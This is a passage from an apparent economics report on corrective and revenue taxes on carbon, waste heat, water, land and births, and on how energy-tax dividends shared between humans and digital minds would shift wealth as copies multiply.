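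Pigou called a version of this mistake a "somewhat specious fallacy". Some writers wanted railways to compensate canals, or towns to hold back electric lighting to protect the earnings of their gasworks. Pigou replied that the old producers' customers gain whatever the producers lose through lower prices. Economists now call such effects pecuniary externalities. Writing about products that become more useful as more people use them, Margolis and a co-author point out that these effects are not market failures.

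A corrective tax is therefore not justified just because others could use scarce resources better than humans do. Anyone who could earn more from the hectare could outbid the family. A family that already owns the land pays no rent, but it gives up the rent or sale price that others offer, and giving up a payment costs as much as making one, as Coase's example of the rancher shows. A tax would charge the family twice for the same use of the land.

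"Better" could also mean producing more welfare rather than more money. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind might get far more happiness from a kilowatt-hour than a rich human does, yet it could still be too poor to outbid that human. This may be a good argument for giving the digital mind money, but it doesn't make the human's heating an external cost, and a tax on heating would also burden poor humans. Coase said that his comparisons measured value only as the market does, and he agreed with the economist Frank Knight that such problems ultimately depend on aesthetics and morals.

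A price covers the cost to other users only if it is free to rise. If a government sells irrigation water for far less than others would pay, farmers will take too much of it. The straightforward remedy is to raise the price to the market level.

The other exception comes from Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. If people could buy insurance against new technology before knowing whether they would be inventors or workers, the winners from AI would compensate workers whose wages fell. Nobody can buy that insurance, so Korinek and Stiglitz regard the price changes caused by new technology as inefficient and see redistribution as a substitute for the missing insurance.

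A digital majority might use this argument too. A mind that didn't know whether it would be human or digital might want insurance against being a digital mind with almost no income, but it would also want insurance against being a human who could no longer afford food. The argument supports payments from the lucky to the unlucky, which a government would base on income or wealth, but it gives no reason to charge people for the amount of land they use.

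### Carbon and energy

Carbon is the clearest case for a corrective tax. Warming harms people through heat, floods and failed harvests, and they have no way to charge emitters for the damage. Helbling calls the atmosphere a global public good and thinks private bargaining over it is unfeasible, because the victims live all over the world and nobody has well-defined rights to the air.

Estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary widely. At an illustrative $100 a tonne, the tax would be $650 a year on the average human's 6.5 tonnes and $150 to $420 a year on a petaflop mind's 1.5 to 4.2 tonnes.

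As the world decarbonised, the ratio of a human's carbon tax to a digital mind's could grow. Clean electricity would remove most of a digital mind's emissions and many of a human's, but not the methane and nitrous oxide from farming. At today's level of 1.4 to 2.5 tonnes a person, the tax on food emissions alone would be $140 to $250. A human might then pay many times as much as a digital mind, though both would pay less than before. Even the full $650 is about 1% of the invented city's income of $60,000 per human. Unless the harm per tonne turns out to be many times larger, a corrective carbon tax can't take much of a rich human's wealth. A government that already taxes every tonne couldn't justify also taxing births for a child's lifetime emissions, because it would be charging for the same harm twice.

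Energy itself is a much worse tax base. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of climate harm, a kilowatt-hour from the grids that supply Google, which emits 345 grams, does about 3.5 cents of harm. By Google's figure of 94 grams, it does less than one cent, and a kilowatt-hour from solar panels does almost none. The invented city's ten-cent tax would exceed the climate damage in all three cases. It would also give nobody a reason to switch from coal to solar power, because it would tax both equally. Dirty power does other harm, such as air pollution, but taxing the pollution itself would address that more accurately.

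### Waste heat

Energy use itself has one external cost, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which warms the planet slightly before it escapes to space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases that humans have added. Carbon dioxide also keeps trapping heat long after the fuel has burned, whereas waste heat stops when the energy use stops.

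Balbi and Lingam give a simple approximation for the warming:

ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / [S(1 − A)]

Here T₀ is the surface temperature in kelvins (288), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). By this formula, today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Warming it by one degree would take roughly eighty times as much waste heat.

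That is a long way off at ordinary rates of growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. An eightyfold increase at that rate takes about two centuries, but it would take about thirty years if all energy use grew by 15% a year. By the paper's formula, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after a little over 300 years of growth at 3%, or between 60 and 70 years at 15%.

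The 15% is a recent growth rate for what the paper calls AI electricity, although the data seem to cover all data centres. Data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so applying their growth rate to everything is a bold extrapolation. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, and the paper concludes that continued growth will require collecting solar energy beyond the Earth. Still, a very large and fast-growing population of digital minds could make waste heat matter.

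A corrective tax on heat would have to distinguish between sources. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth, and add heat only by being darker than what they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10% of sunlight, on a planet that reflects 30%, add about 0.22 units of heat for each unit of energy they collect. This is a lower bound because it assumes that the panels convert all the sunlight they absorb into usable energy.

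For now, the corrective tax rate would be close to zero. If it ever became large, digital minds would probably be the main cause, and as a group they would pay most of the tax.

### Water

Taking water from a shared source can impose an external cost. When a farm pumps from an aquifer, the water level drops and every neighbour has to pump from deeper down. Suppose each cubic metre pumped raises the neighbours' electricity bills by three cents in total. No price covers this cost, because nobody sells the water in the ground. Helbling gives clean water as an example of a good without well-defined property rights. The corrective tax is three cents per cubic metre. A human who needs 500 cubic metres a year, mostly for food, would pay $15 through higher prices, and a petaflop mind that needs 15 cubic metres would pay 45 cents.

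The same tax would be unjustified beside a full river in a rainy country, where using one more cubic metre harms nobody. A uniform national charge per cubic metre would therefore be too high in wet places and too low in dry ones. The tax should also fall on water that a user evaporates or pollutes rather than on water that flows back clean.

Coase's approach suggests that, instead of being taxed, the farms could agree on a safe total, divide it into shares and trade them. A farm that pumped more would have to buy shares or forgo selling its own, so the price of a share would cover the cost to the neighbours. If a data centre arrived and bid up the price of water for the farms, this would be ordinary competition and would not justify a further tax.

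### Land

Occupying land is the clearest case of a cost that the price already covers, since the user pays rent for keeping everyone else out. Some uses of land can still do harm, such as clearing a forest. Pigou mentions buildings in crowded districts that take away air and space for children to play, and he reports Alfred Marshall's suggestion that anyone who builds there should contribute to free playgrounds. A corrective tax would apply to the building or the clearing, because a charge on every hectare would match the damage only if the use of each hectare did the same amount.

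Land is a good source of tax revenue, however. The American reformer Henry George made the classic case in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He proposed taxing only the value of the site, excluding buildings and other improvements, which a tax would discourage. Landlords already charge as much as tenants will pay, which depends on what the site is worth to them. The tax doesn't change that, so landlords can't pass it on. They can't reduce the supply of land to avoid the tax, and leaving a site empty doesn't help because the tax is the same whether or not the site is used. The owner therefore bears the tax, partly through a fall in the price of the land.

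A flat tax per hectare works very differently from a tax on a site's rent. The next table compares a flat tax of $500 with a tax of half the rent, using invented rents for one hectare in a city centre and one of farmland.

| Per year | City-centre hectare | Farm hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Rent before tax | $1,000,000 | $300 |
| Flat tax of $500 per hectare | $500 (0.05% of rent) | $500 (167% of rent) |
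| Tax of 50% of site value | $500,000 | $150 |

The city landlord would hardly notice the flat tax. The farm's owner would lose money on every hectare and give up the land, unless food prices rose enough to cover the tax. Owners would abandon low-value uses such as pasture and forestry first. If food prices did rise that much, a human who eats the produce of 0.6 hectares would pay an extra $300 a year, while a petaflop mind, which needs only 125 square metres of solar panels, would pay about $6.

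Under the tax on site value, the farm stays in use and the human's food costs no more than before. Humans who own land, as many do in Hanson's scenario, could still lose a great deal, but they would lose it as landowners. Humans without land would not bear the tax through their food. A digital majority that cared only about efficiency would therefore choose the tax on value. If it insisted on a charge per hectare, correction could not explain the choice, and George's argument would count against the charge.

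Site value is harder to measure than area because an assessor has to separate the value of the site from the value of the drains, terraces and fertile soil that generations of farmers created. Korinek and Lockwood warn that heavy taxes on things that only look fixed would reduce investment in them. They also note that governments tax fixed resources much less than economic theory recommends.

### Priced out without a tax

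Humans could lose access to land and energy even if nobody taxed either. Korinek and Stiglitz describe how this might happen if AI systems operated autonomously, without human owners. In their scenario, these systems get steadily better at producing goods and at turning energy and silicon into more AI systems, while human biology barely changes. At first, humans benefit from cheaper products, and AI mostly needs things they have little interest in. As AI systems multiply, they compete for land and energy and push up prices. Human incomes eventually buy so little that the human population shrinks, perhaps because people decide they can't afford children rather than because they starve.

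On the previous section's figures, a hectare can power eighty petaflop minds if it is covered in solar panels, or feed fewer than two people if it is farmed. If each digital mind can afford $375 a year for its share of the site, a solar company can offer $30,000 a year for the hectare. Farmers must match that, so the land needed to feed one person costs $18,000 a year instead of $180. This price rise involves no pollution, so the corrective tax on either use of the land is zero.

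A human who owns 0.6 hectares is safe in this example, because the rent rises exactly as fast as the cost of the land that grows the food. Humans start out owning some scarce resources, but Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to be tempted to sell, since AI systems may be more patient and may earn higher returns. The two economists suggest restricting AI systems' purchases of land and giving humans permanent rights to use energy, or else paying them an income that keeps pace with prices. All of this assumes that the AI systems respect human property rights.

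Korinek and Stiglitz also give a reason to tax land for the benefit of humans. If land becomes the scarce factor in an economy full of machine labour, its owners collect the gains from growth while real wages fall. A tax on those gains could compensate workers without distorting the economy. The efficiency argument for George's tax is the same whether the tax is used to protect humans without land from being priced out or to pay digital minds at the expense of humans who own land.

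### Taxing to raise revenue

Efficiency can also mean raising a given amount of revenue with as little waste as possible. In their paper, Korinek and Lockwood consider only this kind of efficiency and explicitly leave out taxes that correct harm.

They calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

If a 1% rise in after-tax pay increases working hours by 0.5%, a tax on labor income can raise at most 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, but only 9.5% when capital receives nine-tenths. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks the worry about the tax base is probably overstated and advises governments not to change their tax systems on the assumption that labor's share will fall.

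If governments turn to consumption taxes, they will have to decide whether to tax some goods more heavily than others. The standard advice today is to tax most goods at the same rate and to help the poor through income taxes and transfers. Korinek and Lockwood think different rates may become worthwhile again once discouraging work is no longer the main harm taxes do. They mention goods that are hard to tax or that people can make at home, and they expect a revival of ideas that Frank Ramsey published in 1927.

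Ramsey's best-known rule could be bad for humans. Roughly, it recommends the highest tax rates on goods that people keep buying when the price rises, because taxing them changes behaviour least. Food, water and warmth at subsistence level fit that description better than almost anything else. Korinek and Lockwood do not recommend taxing them heavily. In their model the government values equality and pays the revenue out in equal shares, so it would weigh the burden on the poor. But a government that cared only about raising revenue while changing behaviour as little as possible would have a standard economic reason to tax these necessities.

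The effect of a footprint tax would also depend on how the law defines consumption. While humans remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when people buy them for final use and exempt businesses, because taxing what firms use in production lowers output. Under the same rule, a footprint tax might exempt the electricity that runs a working digital mind as a business cost, but not the electricity that heats a human's home. Treating digital minds as persons could remove this advantage, since their electricity would then look more like personal consumption, as food is for humans.

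In a later stage, where AI systems own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, about 4%. The best tax moves wealth from AI systems to humans only because the model gives the AI's welfare no weight, so a legislature that counted digital minds as persons could not adopt the result as it stands.

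The most efficient taxes for raising revenue fall on things that owners can no longer change, such as land and past savings. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that critics can call a direct tax on existing capital a form of expropriation, and say that much of the literature leaves such taxes out for this reason. Humans who live on their savings could raise the same objection to a sudden tax on food, heat and land, and the tax's efficiency would not make it legitimate.

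## Has anyone proposed taxing people for the footprint of existing?

Several people have proposed such taxes, though most would charge parents for having a child rather than everyone for having a body. Economists have calculated what a tax on births should be if each new person imposes costs on others, an obstetrician has called for a levy on babies, and philosophers have defended financial incentives to have fewer children. The economists' reasoning is the most relevant to this report because it could apply to any new mind that claims a share of public revenue.

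### Why a pollution tax may not be enough

The economist Jon Harford argued in *The Ultimate Externality* (1998) that efficiency can require a tax on births even when a government already taxes every tonne of carbon at Pigou's rate, though the two taxes seem to charge twice for the same harm. *Altruism, Environmental Externality and Fertility* (Hirazawa, Kamada and Sato, 2006) summarises his model, in which families consume a polluting good, and parents care about their own children but overlook the pollution that one more child adds.

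In *Calculation of a Population Externality*, Bohn and Stuart (2015) explain that the pollution tax falls short because they assume the government refunds the revenue in equal sums. Suppose 100 people each emit ten tonnes a year, pay $1,000 in carbon tax and get $1,000 back. A 101st person arrives and does the same. The newcomer's emissions do $1,000 of harm, but the refund cancels the $1,000 tax payment, so the other 100 bear the harm without compensation. If the newcomer got no refund, the others could share the extra $1,000, and a tax on the birth would then charge twice for the same harm.

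Under a fixed cap on emissions, a birth adds no pollution, but it leaves everyone else with a smaller share of the permitted emissions and of the revenue from selling permits. The newborn gets a share for free, unlike someone who outbids a neighbour for a hectare of land.

Harford's tax on a child equals the present value of the external costs that the child and all the child's descendants will cause. The tax is efficient in a narrow sense. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2006) distinguishes two standards of efficiency that treat people who are never born differently. Bohn and Stuart use the one based only on whether people already alive could be better off. It gives no independent weight to a child who is never born because of the tax, and someone who thinks a happy life is good for the person who lives it could reject the tax for this reason alone.

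### A tax of a fifth of income

In Bohn and Stuart's model, an economy produces output using labour and greenhouse gas emissions. Identical households decide how many children to have, each generation lasts 30 years, and productivity keeps growing. The government then learns that emissions above a certain level would be catastrophic, so it caps them at that level, auctions the permits and shares out the money. Bohn and Stuart fitted the model to world growth between 1990 and 2005, when population rose by 1.4% a year, and assumed that cutting emissions by a quarter would cost 3% of output.

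If the cap freezes emissions at their current level, the best tax on each child starts at 11% of one adult's income and eventually rises to 21%. In American terms, the higher rate is about $10,000 a year for 30 years, which would raise the yearly cost of a child from $13,000 to $23,000. World population peaks at 1.28 times its starting level with the tax and 3.76 times without it. The untaxed population grows until incomes fall so low that parents have no more children than it takes to replace themselves. Allowing for productivity growth, income per adult ends up at about half its level before the cap.

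The tax is so large because the permits become very valuable and every new person receives an equal share of the revenue from them. In the long run, that revenue is more than a third of output, even with the child tax in place. The tax is smaller if emissions are easier to avoid or the population grows more slowly.

| Assumption | Long-run tax per child, as a share of one adult's income |
|---|---|
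| Base case | 21% |
| Cutting emissions by a quarter costs 2% of output, not 3% | 18% |
| Parents care less about how much each child can consume | 7% |
| Population would be constant without any policy | 5% |
| Births respond little to economic incentives | 96% |
| The economy can make 60% of its usual output with no emissions | Peaks at almost 10%, then falls to zero |

An earlier calculation by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad, which Bohn and Stuart discuss, put the cost of one more child at only $200 to $800 in total. Kelly and Kolstad implicitly assumed that an economy with no emissions could still make 93% of its usual output, and that population growth would fade by itself. Both assumptions now look more plausible than the base case. Two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, so the 5% row is probably a better guide than the 21%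 row. Even the 5% row assumes that emissions per person would keep rising without a cap.

*The natalist bias of pollution control* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2012) further complicates the case for a birth tax. It argues that taxing pollution lowers what people earn from work but leaves child-rearing untaxed. Parents then give up less income when they spend time with children, so they have more children. The larger population forces the government to tighten the pollution limit per person. The paper suggests that one solution would be to cap population as well as pollution.

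Hirazawa and colleagues find that a market economy can have too few children even though each child adds to pollution. In their model, parents leave capital to their children and ignore the pollution that it will cause when used in production. They therefore leave too much to each child, which makes each child expensive. The best policy may still tax both births and inheritances, because parents would have too many children once the inheritance tax corrects bequests. But if society values the next generation more than parents do, the best policy may be to pay parents instead.

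### Charging parents for their descendants

Murtaugh and Schlax's *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009) holds parents responsible for their descendants' carbon dioxide emissions in proportion to how closely they are related. It assigns a mother half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and an eighth of each great-grandchild's.

If everyone has two children, the number of descendants doubles with each generation while the share counted for each one halves. A woman has two children who count for a half each, four grandchildren who count for a quarter each and eight great-grandchildren who count for an eighth each. Every generation therefore adds one full lifetime of emissions, and the total grows without limit.

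Murtaugh and Schlax get a finite total because they use United Nations projections in which fertility settles at 1.85 children per woman. Each generation then counts for about 92.5% as much as the one before. Starting from one child, the sum is roughly:

½ × (1 + 0.925 + 0.925² + …) = ½ ÷ 0.075 ≈ 6.7 lifetimes

Their simulations, which also account for people who die young, give a total of 5.9 lifetimes, or 470 years of life, for an American child. At the 2005 rate of about 20 tonnes per American per year, the child adds 9,441 tonnes to the mother's total, 5.7 times what she emits herself. Six changes to her habits and household, such as driving less and installing better windows, would save 486 tonnes over her lifetime.

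The parent's half-share of the child's own emissions accounts for only about 800 of the 9,441 tonnes. The rest comes from grandchildren and later generations, some of them centuries away, and assumes that they all emit as much as Americans did in 2005. The total drops by 94%, to 562 tonnes, if emissions per person fall steadily to half a tonne a year by 2100, and grows to 12,730 tonnes if they rise by half. Murtaugh and Schlax treat constant emissions as a middle case, though they doubt that rich countries could sustain them.

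A tax on this basis would also count the same tonne several times. Two parents are each assigned half of a child's emissions and four grandparents a quarter each, so each generation is assigned the whole. A government that taxed both generations would charge for each tonne twice, or three times if the child also paid a carbon tax. At an illustrative $100 a tonne, each American parent would owe $944,100 per child if emission rates stayed constant, or $56,200 if they fell as in the low scenario. Murtaugh and Schlax did not propose such a tax, and Oregon State University, where they worked, stressed that they were not advocating government controls on population.

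### A levy on babies

The Perth obstetrician Barry Walters proposed, in a letter to the Medical Journal of Australia, that families with more than a set number of children, perhaps two, should pay at least $5,000 at birth for each extra child and then $400 to $800 a year for the rest of the child's life. Under his proposal, users and prescribers of contraception would earn carbon credits to offset their income tax. Walters and Egger (2007), in *Personal carbon trading*, agreed that doctors should reopen the debate about population.

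Walters based the amounts on the cost of planting trees. An average Australian emitted about 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a hectare of mature forest absorbed about six. Allowing for bushfires, disease and the years trees take to grow, he assigned four hectares to each child. Over an 80-year life, the levy comes to between $37,000 and $69,000, or $27 to $51 per tonne. That is a plausible price for carbon, but Walters would have taxed a third child and not a first, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever child emits it. The levy also would not reward a large family for living frugally.

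The proposal was very unpopular. New Matilda's *From Baby Bonus to Breathing Tax* (2007) considers Walters's concerns valid, but quotes one reader who called the proposal "nonsense" and a family campaigner who thought self-important professors should pay carbon tax on their own hot air. Cardinal George Pell, the Archbishop of Sydney, saw it as a sign of how little modern society valued human beings, according to Catholic News Agency (2008). Australia was then paying parents a baby bonus of about $4,187 per child, due to rise to $5,000, so the levy at birth would have done little more than cancel the bonus.

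The most substantial reply came from Smith (2008), a father of four, who objected in *Personal carbon trading* that Walters would judge people by the emissions they were expected to cause rather than those they actually caused. He added that the same logic could punish many sick, old and disabled people, whose care often causes extra emissions, and asked what would happen to those who couldn't pay. A carbon tax avoids the first problem because it charges for actual emissions, but people who need a heated home or a ventilator for medical reasons would still pay more.

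### Heavier bodies

Walters was responding to an article by Egger that presented personal carbon trading as a possible "stealth intervention" against obesity. The epidemiologists Phil Edwards and Ian Roberts argued in 2009 that heavier populations cause more emissions, because larger bodies need more food and take more fuel to move. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that airlines should charge heavier passengers more.

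A tax set to match the climate harm from a heavier body would be small. Someone who eats a tenth more than average adds 0.14 to 0.25 tonnes of food emissions a year, which does $14 to $25 of harm at $100 a tonne. Each hour, an airliner burns extra fuel equal to very roughly 3% of any added weight. On a ten-hour flight, 20 extra kilograms use about six kilograms of fuel and do around $2 of climate harm. Taxes on fuel and farm emissions would cover both, so nobody would need to be weighed.

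### Incentives for smaller families

*Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (Hickey, Rieder and Earl, 2016) makes the fullest philosophical case for using public policy to lower birth rates. It defends three kinds of measures: helping people to choose how many children they have, changing what people want, and offering incentives. Few people object to the first, but many reject the other two as potentially coercive. BioEdge, a critical bioethics site, acknowledges that the three philosophers themselves reject coercive policies.

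Travis Rieder became the public face of the argument after KVCR News' *Should We Be Having Kids In The Age Of Climate Change?* (2016) described him urging a class of students to have few children or none. The Washington Times (2016) reported that he favoured tax breaks for the poor and tax penalties for the rich, "a kind of 'carbon tax on kids.'" Charging the rich more makes some sense as climate policy, because their children will probably emit more. It also makes the measure less like Bohn and Stuart's tax, which is based on each child's claim to an equal share of revenue and would be the same for every family.

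R Street Institute's *No, a child tax is not like a carbon tax* dismissed the idea as the sort of ridiculous claim that gets philosophers into the press. In The Conversation, Rieder answered critics who thought he was overreacting or that his proposals would wreck the economy. In *Fertility, immigration, and the fight against climate change*, the three philosophers also rejected the objection that far fewer births would damage the world economy and undermine efforts against poverty.

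### What else a new person brings

All these proposals count the harm a new person does and leave out most of the good. Bohn and Stuart acknowledge that they study only one external effect among many, and they mention two benefits. A larger population can produce more knowledge, which many people can use without depleting it. And where workers' taxes pay for current pensions, a child's lifetime contributions support a whole generation of retired people, not only the parents who bore most of the cost of raising the child. Bohn and Stuart suggest that such benefits may partly explain why many governments subsidise children.

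In *An Externality Exercise*, the economist David Friedman describes trying to add up the good and bad effects that one person's child has on everyone else. He couldn't estimate them accurately enough to tell whether the total was positive or negative, and so whether governments should tax births or subsidise them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tax existence on grounds of efficiency. They would need to estimate the value to others of everything a person will ever do, which is even harder than estimating the damage from one tonne of carbon, as a carbon tax requires.

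In *My child, whose emissions?*, Olsaretti and Trifan argue that because society needs some new people, everyone should share the carbon costs of raising them, as everyone shares the carbon costs of roads and national defence. Charging those costs to parents alone would let everyone else benefit for free. But Olsaretti and Trifan also think some prospective parents may have good reason to have one fewer child, if this isn't unreasonably burdensome, because they are uniquely placed to prevent a chain of emissions.

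Population also changes too slowly for birth taxes to do much about warming in the next few decades. Rieder has said that lowering global fertility by half a child per woman "could be the thing that saves us". That would mean roughly a fifth fewer births, or about 26 million fewer a year. After 25 years, the world would have 650 million fewer people than otherwise, or about 7% fewer. Even if young children emitted as much as adults, this would cut total emissions over those 25 years by less than 4%.

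*Family Planning and Climate Change* attributes three-quarters of the historical increase in emissions to population growth, and treats family planning as an integral part of climate policy. Fewer births could still make a large difference over a century or more, but only if people kept emitting at today's rates long after governments hope to have stopped almost all emissions. If governments don't achieve that, warming will already be severe by the time most of the savings arrive.

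### Would the same reasoning tax digital copies?

Harford wrote about human families, as did Bohn and Stuart, but the argument about shared revenue doesn't depend on biology. If digital minds receive the same payment from public revenue as humans do, each new copy leaves less for everyone else, so treating babies and copies alike would mean taxing both.

The invented city from the first section shows how large each tax would be. Suppose using a kilowatt-hour does four cents of harm, and the city divides all its energy tax revenue equally among its 1,000 humans and 500,000 digital minds. The table shows how one newcomer affects everyone else, assuming a human child uses as much energy as an adult.

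| Yearly effect on others | Human child, 4-cent tax | Digital copy, 4-cent tax | Human child, 10-cent tax | Digital copy, 10-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy tax the newcomer pays | +$480.00 | +$4.00 | +$1,200.00 | +$10.00 |
| Harm from the newcomer's energy use | −$480.00 | −$4.00 | −$480.00 | −$4.00 |
| Payment the newcomer receives | −$4.95 | −$4.95 | −$12.38 | −$12.38 |
| Net effect | −$4.95 | −$4.95 | +$707.62 | −$6.38 |

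When the energy tax equals the harm, a child and a copy cost the others the same amount, even though the child uses 120 times as much energy. The tax already covers the difference in footprint, so the only remaining cost is the payment. An even-handed tax on newcomers would be $4.95 a year each, which is trivial for a human family with $60,000 but about an eighth of the digital mind's $40 income.

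At ten cents, the human child pays much more than the harm it causes, so everyone else gains from the birth. The same reasoning that supports a tax on copying would then support a subsidy for having children. A city could not use Harford's argument to defend taxing births while also charging well above the damage, or taxing births while letting digital minds copy themselves for free.

Copying makes the problem more urgent because digital minds might double their numbers in days. Bohn and Stuart estimate that raising a child takes almost a quarter of an adult's income, including the parent's time, which limits how fast a human population can grow. A copy starts with everything the original knows and takes nobody's time to raise. If the shared revenue comes from a fixed source, such as land rent or a capped number of permits, doubling the number of minds halves everyone's payment. Shulman and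 Bostrom describe a version of this problem when they worry that a universal income would fall below what a human needs. A tax on copying is one answer, though a full calculation would also have to credit each copy with the ideas it produced and the other taxes it paid.

The case for this tax depends on copies having a claim on public revenue. If they have none, a company that runs a million copies of a model it owns would pay the corrective tax on their electricity, and the copies would not reduce anyone's share of the revenue.

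Governments could also protect existing recipients without taxing newcomers. De la Croix and Gosseries quote earlier proposals for dividing emission rights among countries by their population in a past year, or counting only people above a certain age, so that no country gains by having more births. A city could similarly make new minds wait before they receive payments, or give each current resident a permanent share of the revenue, which parents would divide among their children and digital minds among their copies.

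Bohn and Stuart show that permanent shares of this kind would make the birth tax unnecessary in their model, because each family would bear the cost of its own growth. They doubt that any government could guarantee that the shares would be permanent, since a later one could take them away. If most voters in a city were recent copies, each with only a small fraction of an original share, they would be tempted to vote for this.

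## How much could humans lose, and who would receive the money?

The same energy tax could leave the average human $438 a year richer or $1,096 poorer, depending only on who receives the revenue. These figures come from an illustration with invented numbers, in which ten billion humans each use 2,500 watts, slightly more than today's average, and a trillion digital minds each use ten watts. The tax is five cents per kilowatt-hour, and at first nobody changes their energy use. Ten watts is optimistic for a digital mind, because running one that needs a petaflop on so little power would take hardware about 125 times as efficient as the 2026 chips described earlier.

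Over a year, a human uses 21,915 kilowatt-hours and pays $1,096 in tax, while a digital mind uses 88 and pays $4.38. Humans pay $11 trillion in total and digital minds pay $4.4 trillion. Humans make up 1% of all minds but pay 71% of the tax.

### Sharing out the revenue

The next table shows how much each mind gains or loses in a year, after tax, under four uses of the revenue.

| Use of the revenue | Human | Digital mind |
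|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend for every mind | −$1,081 | +$10.81 |
| Equal dividend for humans only | +$438 | −$4.38 |
| Equal dividend for digital minds only | −$1,096 | +$10.96 |
| Spending that benefits neither group | −$1,096 | −$4.38 |

If every mind gets the same dividend, each receives $15.19, and $10.8 trillion a year passes from humans to digital minds. If only humans get the dividend, each receives $1,534, which more than repays the tax. The table covers only money, so it leaves out any benefit from cleaner air or a cooler climate.

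Excluding humans from the dividend would add only 15 cents to each digital mind's payment, because humans are such a small part of the population. A digital majority could therefore offer everyone the same payment, which looks fair, and still receive 99% of the money.

A simple rule gives the result for any mind when everyone shares the revenue equally:

net gain = t × (ē − e)

Here t is the tax rate, e is the mind's own energy use and ē is the average use of all minds. The rule holds because n minds pay t × n × ē in total, so each receives t × ē and pays t × e. Minds that use less than the average gain, and those that use more lose.

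In this example the average is only 35 watts. No human can get below that, since the food a body needs supplies about 100 watts. If only humans receive the dividend, the total energy everyone uses is divided by the number of humans, which gives 3,500 watts. The average human uses 1,000 watts less than that and so gains $438.

A government could divide the money fairly without paying everyone the same sum. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom put equal resources ahead of equal welfare. Many governments pay disabled people extra because their lives cost more, and a government could pay humans extra for the same reason. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that it might instead pay whoever benefits most from each dollar, which would favour minds that are cheap to run. The $1,096 that covers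 one human's tax would cover the tax of 250 digital minds.

### How copying dilutes the dividend

In a world with only humans, an equal dividend works well. The average human gets back exactly what they pay, and a frugal human who uses 1,500 watts gains a net $438 a year. The table shows how this changes as digital minds join, assuming the tax rate and everyone's energy use stay the same.

| Digital minds per human | Dividend | Average human | Frugal human (1,500 W) | Digital mind |
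|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,096 | $0 | +$438 | – |
| 1 | $550 | −$546 | −$107 | +$546 |
| 10 | $104 | −$992 | −$554 | +$99 |
| 100 | $15.19 | −$1,081 | −$642 | +$10.81 |
| 1,000 | $5.47 | −$1,090 | −$652 | +$1.09 |

Humans lose half of the most they could lose when digital minds equal them in number, and about nine-tenths when there are ten digital minds for each human. Further copying costs humans little more and mainly reduces what each digital mind receives.

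As with newcomers to the invented city, a new mind's effect on everyone else depends on the difference between what it pays in and what it takes out. In the world of a trillion digital minds, a new copy pays $4.38 a year and receives $15.19, so everyone else together loses $10.81 a year.

The dividend could even cover the cost of running a new copy. If, as in the invented city, electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour before tax and hardware costs a digital mind as much as electricity does, running a ten-watt mind costs $17.53 a year before tax. At a tax of five cents, the net gain of $10.81 doesn't cover that cost, so the mind still has to work. At ten cents, the net gain is $21.61, and a digital mind could live on the dividend without working. Its owners or friends could keep making copies until there were about 124 digital minds per human, when the net gain would no longer cover the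 cost of another idle copy. At fifty cents, this limit rises to about 620 per human, and human tax payments would be supporting six trillion digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden debris, to suggest how a society might respond. They expect the law would then limit reproduction, perhaps with a quota of permits or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. A bond could also protect the dividend. At a 4% return, a bond of about $270 would earn the $10.81 a year that a new copy costs the other recipients, so nobody would profit by making copies just to collect dividends.

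### When the tax uses up savings

Many people who live on investments could afford to lose $1,081 a year. Suppose a human who can no longer earn wages has $500,000 in investments that return 4% a year after inflation, or $20,000. This person spends $18,000 a year on everything except the tax. If every mind receives an equal dividend, the person spends $19,081 in total and still saves $919.

The human's savings start to shrink when the tax rate passes about 9.3 cents, because the net loss then exceeds their $2,000 annual surplus. At fifty cents, ten times the original rate, the net loss is $10,806 and total spending is $28,806. Spending exceeds income by $8,806 in the first year, and the gap then grows because smaller savings earn less.

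To find out how long the money lasts, let W be the human's wealth at the start of a year, r the return and c total yearly spending, including the net loss from the tax. A year later, wealth is:

(1 + r)W − c

A fortune of c/r would earn exactly c and last forever. Here that is $720,000, so the human starts $220,000 short. Substituting the expression above shows that this gap grows by a factor of 1 + r each year:

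c/r − [(1 + r)W − c] = (1 + r)(c/r − W)

The money runs out when the gap has grown to the whole of c/r. If W₀ is the starting wealth, the number of years is therefore:

T = ln[c / (c − rW₀)] / ln(1 + r)

At fifty cents, the gap must grow 3.27-fold, which takes 30 years at 4%. The formula applies only when spending exceeds the return on the starting wealth.

| Tax per kWh | Net loss per year | How long $500,000 lasts |
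|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1,081 | Indefinitely |
| 10 cents | $2,161 | 123 years |
| 20 cents | $4,322 | 58 years |
| 50 cents | $10,806 | 30 years |
| $1 | $21,611 | 18 years |

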